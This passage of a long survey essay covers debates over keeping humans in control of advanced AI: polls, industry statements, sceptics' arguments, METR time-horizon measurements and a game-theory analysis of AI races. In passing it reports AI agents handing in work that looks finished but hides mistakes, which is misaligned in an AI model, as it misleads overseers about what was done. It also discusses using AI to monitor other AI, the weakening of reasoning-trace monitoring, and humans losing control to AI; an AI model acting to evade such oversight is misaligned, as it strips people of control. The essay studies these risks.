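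Even a unanimous vote to hand over power permanently would leave out people who have not been born. Voters can choose a government for their grandchildren only if the grandchildren can later dismiss it. Under the consent argument, AI in government is therefore acceptable if people can remove it, but any handover they can't undo is not.

### The worth of doing things oneself

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), the blogger Jack Despain Zhou also states for the record that he does not consent. His deeper objection is that he wouldn't want the proposed future even if it worked. He writes that "the only future worth building is one that allows us to perfect ourselves". A friend of his, who had never tried to complete Pokémon Blue at speed, used Claude to break the world record for computer-assisted completion of the game after a couple of days of typing prompts. Zhou has spent years developing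 his own way of writing, and now notices Claude's style in conference talks, videos and his inbox.

Machines can't make this kind of value obsolete by being better, just as helicopters haven't made mountaineering pointless. But not everything people do has this kind of value. Gregory Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton, argues in Compact that the meaning of a vocation depends on its result. A surgeon finds meaning in the work because it heals people. A surgeon who operated mainly to feel fulfilled, knowing that a machine would do it as well or better, would not feel fulfilled for long. Conti expects that machines which surpass people will leave them only hobbies. He therefore sees the value of human effort as a reason to stop AI development now, but thinks it would give people little reason to stay in charge once such machines existed.

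Whether people should keep governing themselves if machines could do it better depends partly on what politics is for. If it is only a means to ends such as peace and good hospitals, people who insisted on governing badly themselves would be harming others, including the sick, for their own satisfaction. But if part of its purpose is for people to work out how they want to live together, a machine can't do that for them, just as it can't get fit for them.

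Zhou argues for the second view on the grounds that every person and every society is a coalition of conflicting wills, with "no view from nowhere" from which a mind could decide what they all really want. If he is right, greater wisdom wouldn't settle political disagreement, because ignorance isn't its only cause. This is a strong objection to Scott Alexander's godlike AI, which people would ask to arrange the world, but a weaker one to his Parliament of Angels, where AIs would go on bargaining on behalf of people who disagree. Zhou also distrusts anyone with absolute power, so his argument supports dividing power at least as much as it supports keeping humans in charge.

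### What AI leaders said in autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, several leading figures in the AI industry had publicly endorsed human control. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* takes its title from a September post by OpenAI's Sam Altman. He said AI companies must avoid two outcomes: humanity losing control of the future to AI, and one person or company using a very powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else. He called for slower progress but not a halt.

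Altman became more insistent over the following weeks. On 2 November he told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that there must be "no room for debate" about people staying in control, according to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). He wrote on X that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress", as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported. At the New York Times's DealBook Summit, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, rejected even a gradual handover of control. Business Today reports that Altman wanted companies to guard against accidental transfers as well as deliberate ones. He also alluded to Elon Musk's prediction that people will end up like pet Labradors, a future Altman doesn't want. In 2017 he had thought the merging of people and machines probably could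 not be stopped.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, posted a similar warning on 22 November. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying it is hard to imagine people controlling either unlimited recursive self-improvement or a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are. He criticised the "lazy" assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he added the next day that "this path is not inevitable". Wang accepts that humans may lose control by default, but thinks they can still avoid a handover, which would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

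These statements are also good publicity. Altman told his audience in Abu Dhabi that support for human control "differentiates us from other AI companies", shortly after OpenAI signed agreements with the emirate. Companies' sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost", and Wang said Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. But The Tribune cites a Washington Post report that the leading companies kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

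Jan Leike of Anthropic disavows the silent consensus, but Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes his hope of building an AI that is as good at alignment research as people are and "that we trust more than ourselves" to do it well. He isn't contradicting himself, because an AI could do this research without being in charge. But alignment research includes working out whether later AIs will obey people. If human researchers could no longer check the answer, they would keep formal authority over the machines while relying on an AI's assessment that the machines would obey them.

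### What the public wants

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026), published on 28 November, reports a poll in which the firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies regard as success. Of those questioned, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent had a negative view of a future run by AI, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. A world without work appealed to 20 per cent, while 65 per cent opposed it.

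The same poll asked about living like "pet dogs", which *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) paraphrases as a blissful life, free of material worries, in which people have little role or control. Two-thirds said no. This is striking because the life described was comfortable and people would have given up only influence. But few adults like being compared to a dog, and more people might have said yes to living like a rich pensioner with no vote.

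The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered US voters in late September about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, "including scientific research, strategy, and persuasion". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it, and that 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The two results are consistent, but they don't show how many opponents would change their minds if they trusted the controls.

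Other polls combine separate issues in one question. In a June Center Square poll with 2,585 respondents, 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool controlled by humans, according to The Lion's *Poll* (2026). The alternative was that AI should eventually qualify for legal rights or personhood, so neither answer suited anyone who wanted to protect AIs from cruelty without giving them any power. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that, in a September Data for Progress survey of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68 per cent supported a bill that would pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Some of them may have wanted only the pause.

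Support for slowing AI is broad, but support for stopping it varies between polls. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September, 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not to stop it. But two months later, 58 per cent told Blue Rose that they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. People may have become more worried in the meantime, or pushing a button may have sounded easier than passing a law.

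Polls outside the United States show similar but less one-sided opinion than the American polls on superintelligence. For Politico, Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France) between 13 and 15 September. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 45 and 51 per cent in each country thought AI was already advanced enough and its development should pause. Between 31 and 40 per cent wanted work on more powerful models to continue.

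Lovely's prediction that no public would vote to build its own replacement therefore looks plausible, at least for the United States, but a referendum on AI progress in general might be close. People could also give up control through habit, despite their stated wishes. Someone who tells a pollster that humans should make all major decisions may still ask a chatbot which medical treatment to choose.

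### "The Plan is No Plan"

Defenders of human control still have to explain how people would keep it. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz sums up the position of AI companies that reject handover as "The Plan is No Plan", and the same complaint applies to anyone else who defends human primacy. Ball partly agrees, conceding that the silent consensus became a consensus "for a reason", because it is hard to describe how people would stay in control alongside vastly superhuman machines.

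This objection doesn't make handover safer. People who want to hand over control have no proven way to check that an AI is aligned, so both sides are missing an essential part of their plan. But if superintelligence arrives anyway, people who meant to stay in charge and never worked out how will probably lose control by accident to machines nobody chose.

The simplest reply is not to build superintelligence, the one way out that Mowshowitz allows. In *Chapter 8* of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that AGI is not inevitable and proposes a way to prevent it. OpenAI partly agrees. In a post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company would rather give up superintelligence altogether than let people lose control of the future to it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

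The two men also proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their reasoning that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The proposal answers Mowshowitz because it would keep AI at a level that people could still supervise.

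It needs a way to measure intelligence, though, and OpenAI's leading candidate is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gave the actual next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower score. Language models have predicted text better than people for years, so the score doesn't directly show when a model is too far ahead of people to control. Perplexity also describes a single model, so it doesn't reflect how much more many copies can do together. Altman said in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics with 10,000 agents working together for about four days.

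Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, offers the most developed reply. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), he described the popular picture of a powerful, loving AI that looks after humanity as "an AI benevolent dictator". According to Mowshowitz's summary, he proposes instead that people use AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them too weak to endanger the world. No machine would need lasting authority over society, because the aligned AIs would work more like a police force under human command.

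Barak himself thinks people on the current path will fail at this and quickly lose control. Invented figures can illustrate why the pace matters. Suppose aligned systems start out twice as capable as misaligned ones, but careful testing limits them to doubling their capabilities every five months, while careless developers double theirs every four. The lead would disappear after 20 months. A cap on the rate of progress would prevent this if it also bound the careless developers, but according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

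People would also have to know which systems belonged in the police force. At the DealBook Summit, Brockman said that researchers now monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and that this may work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. If people had to ask one AI whether another was trustworthy, they would again face Leike's problem of trusting a machine more than themselves.

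## The view that AI will not make people obsolete

Defenders of human primacy mostly accept that machines will outperform people at many tasks, but argue that people should stay in charge. Other critics doubt that machines will replace people in every area. The most careful of them argue that building a capable model is only an early step towards replacing anyone, and that the later steps are slow and create new work for people. They don't claim that AI is useless or that progress is about to stop.

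### Invention, products and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, which people will adopt gradually and can keep under control. They count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes their complaint that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as "akin to a separate species". Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence, as it is usually described, incoherent.

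Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, which produces new methods; innovation, which turns methods into products; and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave language models as an example of a method and AI code editors as an example of a product, and noted a "big gap" between models and products.

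A technology can take much longer to spread than to invent. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they redesigned their buildings and production lines decades later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, with its use there lagging decades behind what the technology can do. They also think exam results are a poor guide to economic impact, because a model can pass a bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job.

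Better models alone don't refute this argument. In September 2025, the two warned in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that readers who had come round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. Rapid adoption would be evidence against their view, for example if hospitals let machines make decisions within a year or two of the machines becoming able to make them.

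Their argument is weakest inside AI companies, where the people who invent the tools are also the first to use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, which researchers used mostly as an assistant. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. If METR is right, invention can speed up even if courts and hospitals adopt AI no faster than before.

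Narayanan and Kapoor also expect human work to shift towards controlling AI. When factory machines took over much manual labour, people moved into setting up, monitoring and repairing the machines. Similarly, more jobs would consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they had done it.

Something like this has already happened at OpenAI. In October each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). But in factories, people could move from manual work into control because control was mental work, which the machines couldn't do. AI can, and it may learn to check other AIs better than people can. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred help from the company's newest internal model to help from a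 mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that control also includes setting goals and taking responsibility for the results, which require authority more than skill. People would then keep these jobs because society reserved them for people, whether or not machines could do them.

### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell rejects the idea that AI is a rival mind. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), published in *Science*, he and Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compared large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use knowledge that others have gathered but are not minds. A market price, for example, summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a chatbot summarizes what millions of people have written. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026),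 Farrell and Shalizi mock writers who treat AGI as an "alkahest", the alchemists' universal solvent, that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

In his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, Farrell objects to talk of "machine gods" because people who expect one stop asking about anything except its intentions. He thinks it extremely likely that intelligence greater than ours is possible, but very unlikely that high intelligence requires strong intentions or that current AI designs lead to superintelligence. He concludes that the situation where alignment would be most worrying is very unlikely.

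That is an argument against fearing a machine with purposes of its own, but it gives little reason to think jobs are safe, because a machine with no intentions can still replace a translator. Human obsolescence also doesn't depend on current designs, since researchers may find better ones.

Farrell also discusses the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In 2026 an OpenAI model proved that, with an outside force acting on the fluid, their solutions can "blow up", or become infinite, in a finite time. The mathematician Nestor Guillen, whom Farrell quotes, had argued before the announcement that mathematicians should greet such a result with communal pride, because people have always survived by pooling more knowledge than any one of them could handle. He may be right about who deserves the credit, but the result is still new, just as a doctoral student's theorem is new even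 though it builds on centuries of other people's mathematics. The proof is hard to reconcile with the cruder claim, common among sceptics a few years ago, that language models can only repeat what people have already written.

The comparison with earlier social technologies is more reassuring about people in general than about particular groups. Printing put scribes out of work, but printers, authors and readers still had to be human. Unlike a printing press, an AI can write a text, edit it and act on it.

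### Doubts about the forecasts

The science writer Adam Becker disputes the predictions themselves in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that Ray Kurzweil and others mistake a period of exponential growth for a law of nature, when all such growth eventually ends. He also doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could keep raising in itself, as I. J. Good's intelligence explosion seems to require.

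Becker is right that a line on a graph is not an explanation, but a trend that must end somewhere could still last until machines overtake people. Forecasters have also erred by being too cautious. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best models would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this prediction already felt much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five. That estimate was very rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

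### What METR's time horizons measure

Cotra's forecast uses a measure called the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The model itself may finish much sooner.

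In March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after about six more doublings, or 22 months. Becker's warning applies to this projection, but the trend has not flattened so far.

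A success rate of 50 per cent is low for most jobs, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out. How much this matters depends on whether failures are easy to spot. If a company can recognise a bad result automatically, it can run the model three times and get at least one good result with a probability of

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875,

assuming that the attempts are independent. If it can't, a person has to check the work, which may take nearly as long as doing it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents hand in work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take people a lot of correcting.

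METR's original tasks were easy to check because a computer had to score them. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences from real work that METR acknowledged. The tasks involved no other agents to cooperate or compete with, seldom required careful use of a limited resource, and rarely penalized mistakes.

OpenAI's figures for its own research suggest that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. In October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Those tasks are about a tenth as long as the longest that METR estimates AI can complete half the time. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at writing code for the systems that serve finished models (25 per cent). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam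 finds an even larger gap when AI must succeed 80 per cent of the time. He calculates that it does so only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while benchmark trends would predict tasks 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing generally skilled programmers, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster.

At METR's doubling rate, AI would close a tenfold gap in about a year. Naam thinks AI is improving more slowly than that at real work, but it is improving. OpenAI's agents completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23 per cent of tasks half as long in March. The length of task they could handle therefore seems to have more than doubled in seven months, although OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate.

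Models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised. Companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is difficult when nobody can quickly check them. Epoch AI, a research institute, likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics.

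This gap may be closing too. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant, and one credited Codex with key insights.

### Paid projects and easy questions

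Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI agents on projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Each agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether its result is at least as good. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

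AI no longer does badly on paid projects of this kind, although the best agent still falls short on more than half of them. In 2025 a sceptic could fairly say that AI did well on exams but badly at paid work. The index covers only work that someone can do alone at a computer from a written brief, so it leaves out all physical jobs, including nursing and plumbing. It also leaves out much of what freelancers do, such as finding out what a client wants and fixing problems when the client is unhappy.

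*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to about 86 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

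Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often AI fails at simple things. But even rare failures add up in a long job. If a machine has a 97 per cent chance of getting each step right, and its mistakes are independent, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). People make mistakes too, but their colleagues have a fair idea of which ones to expect, whereas a model that can do advanced mathematics may fail at a task as simple as counting mugs.

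### Delay or denial

The sceptics' claims about what AI can do have held up less well than their claims about how people will use it. Models have produced original mathematics and done paid projects to a professional standard, and growth in the length of the tasks they can complete has not levelled off. Slow adoption and unreliable performance are still good reasons to doubt that mass replacement is imminent, but neither shows that it won't happen.

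Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which spread slowly but eventually reached almost everywhere and replaced steam engines in factories. Reliability also seems to improve as models do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the gap between what a model could get right at least once and what it got right every time was 80 percentage points for the worst of the 18 models and under 8 for the best. Physical work may take longer to automate because robots have to be built, paid for and maintained, but this too suggests only a delay.

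This may be why people who disagree about AI and jobs contradict each other less than they seem to. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from the Lex Fridman podcast and found that 82 per cent of the pairs on existential risk were incompatible, but only 37 per cent of those on employment were. Someone who expects AI to change work slowly over 40 years can agree with someone who expects it to do most jobs eventually.

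Trust also depends partly on time. The newsletter writer James Pethokoukis titled an article about METR's results *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and companies may well become surer as they gain experience. Accountability is different, because the law can require a human to answer for a diagnosis or a prison sentence. A legislature can keep that rule indefinitely, or repeal it under pressure from hospitals and courts that want to save money.

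## Can a technology be refused?

Once machines can do a job better than people, a law that reserves the job for people will be under constant pressure. Societies could avoid that pressure by refusing to build the machines, but according to the inevitability thesis, they can't refuse. Vernor Vinge thought competition would defeat any ban, and Richard Sutton starts from the premise that nobody has unified control over humanity. Other writers go further and argue that people have never had much say over technology.

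### The case that technology sets its own course

In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French thinker Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including advertising and office management as well as machines. He argued that once people can measure which method works best, nobody really chooses it, because anyone who prefers a worse method loses to people who use the better one. He called technique autonomous because he thought moral and political objections had so little effect on it.

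People in AI companies sometimes describe their industry this way. On thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced a post by an OpenAI employee known as roon, who thinks betting on AGI has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades. Roon wrote that an organisation ends up bringing AGI about faster, whatever its original goal.

Ellul did not think the outcome was certain, though. In a foreword for American readers, he allowed that enough people might notice the danger and decide to change course, so his claim is about what happens if they do not.

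The American economist Robert Heilbroner defended a narrower claim in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He thought technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order, because each depends on knowledge and skills that earlier ones supplied. Nobody could have built a nuclear power station before learning to handle electricity. But this order doesn't determine when each technology arrives, and a society can stop partway through the sequence. Heilbroner also limited his determinism to a period of history in which capitalism had unleashed technical change and the institutions for guiding it were still rudimentary. If he was right, better institutions would give people more control over technology.

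Bostrom (2009) stated the idea most exactly in *The Future of Humanity*, as the technological completion conjecture. He proposed that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease. This requires only that research in general continues. Nobody has to pursue a particular capability, because better instruments and wider knowledge may eventually make a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

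Bostrom offered this as a conjecture and described two ways it could be false. A capability might remain too difficult forever, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed. The second would be a lasting refusal, so the conjecture assumes that no such refusal will happen and can't be used to prove that none will. Bostrom added that people who obtain a capability may never use it. Even if someone will one day be able to build superintelligence, it doesn't follow that it will take over people's jobs or governments.

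The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, are much less cautious. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

Their main evidence is that separate people often invent the same thing at the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in 1937. On the same day in 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of a nearly identical design. In *What Technology Wants*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2010) also concluded from such cases that if history were replayed, much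 the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

Some invented figures show what these coincidences prove. Suppose ten teams are working on an invention, and each has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding within ten years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

If one team gives up, the chance is still 96 per cent. If nine give up, it falls to 30 per cent, and if all ten do, to zero. Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that no single inventor or company can stop a technology by abstaining. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if nearly everyone abstained, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. The examples also include only technologies that people did invent.

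Barnett and colleagues also cite the Aztecs and the Spanish as an example of convergence. Both had irrigation, currency, cities on a grid and professional armies, although their ancestors had been separated for more than 10,000 years. But convergence has limits too. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but seem never to have used them for transport, probably because they had no animals to pull carts. This fits Bostrom's view that a society can have a capability without using it.

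One argument for full automation rests on cost. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a company could send a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms and employ nobody. Its proponents infer that there is no real choice between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose a direction by developing some technologies sooner than others. The cleaning example explains why employers would want the robots, but the law could forbid them, as it forbids other things employers want.

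The political theorist Langdon Winner offered a different explanation of why technology seems out of control. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he took Ellul's observations seriously but explained them as the result of human habits. People adjust their goals to suit the machines and organisations they already have, which he called reverse adaptation. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he described societies as sleepwalking through technical changes that deserved as much debate as new laws. He did not consider this inevitable, because societies could become aware of what they were doing. His explanation works less well for the heads of AI companies, who have publicly described the dangers and continued to build AI.

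### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's answer

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, became worried about technology after meeting Ray Kurzweil in 1998. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Joy feared machines and organisms that could copy themselves, because a single mistake could spread. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and, where necessary, "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". According to an article on the website of IATP, a farm-policy institute, he cited America's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent and wanted scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics so that others could verify compliance.

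Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* presents an economic argument against relinquishment, that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". In his letter in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, Kurzweil added that abandoning broad fields would push them underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise. But he accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular dangerous lines of work, to gain time for building defences.

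Max More went further in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so he saw no way to stop every company and hidden group from working on technologies with huge benefits. He thought voluntary relinquishment was a utopian fantasy and enforced relinquishment would be a "frightening dystopia". The second objection is that a ban would do harm, and someone who relies on it is no longer claiming that a ban is impossible.

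The worry about driving research underground is stronger for genetics than for the most capable AI. A small laboratory can edit genes, but training a leading model takes a data centre that costs billions, uses as much electricity as a city and relies on chips from very few manufacturers, so inspectors could find it. This may not last, because better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce what a secret project would need. Bostrom expects neglected technologies to get built in this way.

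### A race between two rivals

Suppose two rivals, A and B, which could be companies or countries, must each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly what people mean when they say that nobody can stop.

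Now lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2 and leave everything else the same. If B holds back, A does better by holding back too (3 against 2). If B races, A still does better by racing (1 against 0). Both outcomes are now stable, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. If A thinks the chance that B will hold back is *p*, then A expects 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better when

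3*p* > 1 + *p*, so *p* > 0.5.

A should hold back if it is more than 50 per cent sure that B will.

A plausible fear of losing control is enough to lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 2. If a lone racer has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AI and values that outcome at −16, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent.

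So whether a race is avoidable may depend on the payoffs, which people can influence. Penalties make racing less attractive, and inspections give each side a reason to trust the other. Belief in the inevitability thesis could also help to make it true. If both sides become convinced that the other will race, *p* falls below 0.5 and they race, even though both would have preferred that neither did.

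American officials have given two reasons for racing. Axios quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He is saying that *p* is close to zero, and inspections might change his mind. He added that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters", which makes the payoff for holding back alone much worse than 0. If that payoff were −5, A would need to be about 86 per cent sure that B would hold back too. President Trump's reason is the size of the prize. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes him as saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." Someone who believes that would want to race even if China were certain to stop, so inspections alone wouldn't persuade them.

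Rivals also watch each other over time. Suppose the first game repeats, and both sides agree that if either one races, the other will race forever after. A side that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Holding back is then the better choice, even with the original payoffs, as long as each round has more than a one in three chance of being followed by another. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes a game-theory analysis by researchers at MIT and Columbia, who found that rival AI firms could slow down together if they had trust and transparency. But recursive self-improvement might let a cheat win outright in the first round, leaving nobody able to punish it.

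### What happened when people refused

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that history contains far more technological restraint than people remember, partly because things nobody built leave few traces. The research group AI Impacts has collected similar cases of what it calls "resisted technological temptations", where people passed up a technology despite strong incentives to pursue it. Such a collection can show what successful refusals had in common, but not how often refusal succeeds, since researchers who look for restraint will find it, just as Barnett and colleagues found failures.

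Human cloning is the clearest example of a technology being refused. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018. Dozens of countries ban the cloning of babies, and thirty years after Dolly nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Most people find the idea repugnant, the technique fails often enough to be dangerous, and few parents would want it. Barnett and colleagues accept cloning as a counterexample but think it tells us little, because a country that cloned people would wait decades for any advantage. They are right about this difference. AI can make money within weeks, so it is much harder to refuse.

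Restraint over editing the genes of future children broke down sooner. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create edited babies before researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and apart from a third child from the same experiment, nobody has confirmed another birth. Restraint recovered because the edited children gave no one else a reason to hurry. A company that secretly built a superintelligence would alarm its rivals far more, and if it lost control of the system, there might be no chance to restore restraint.

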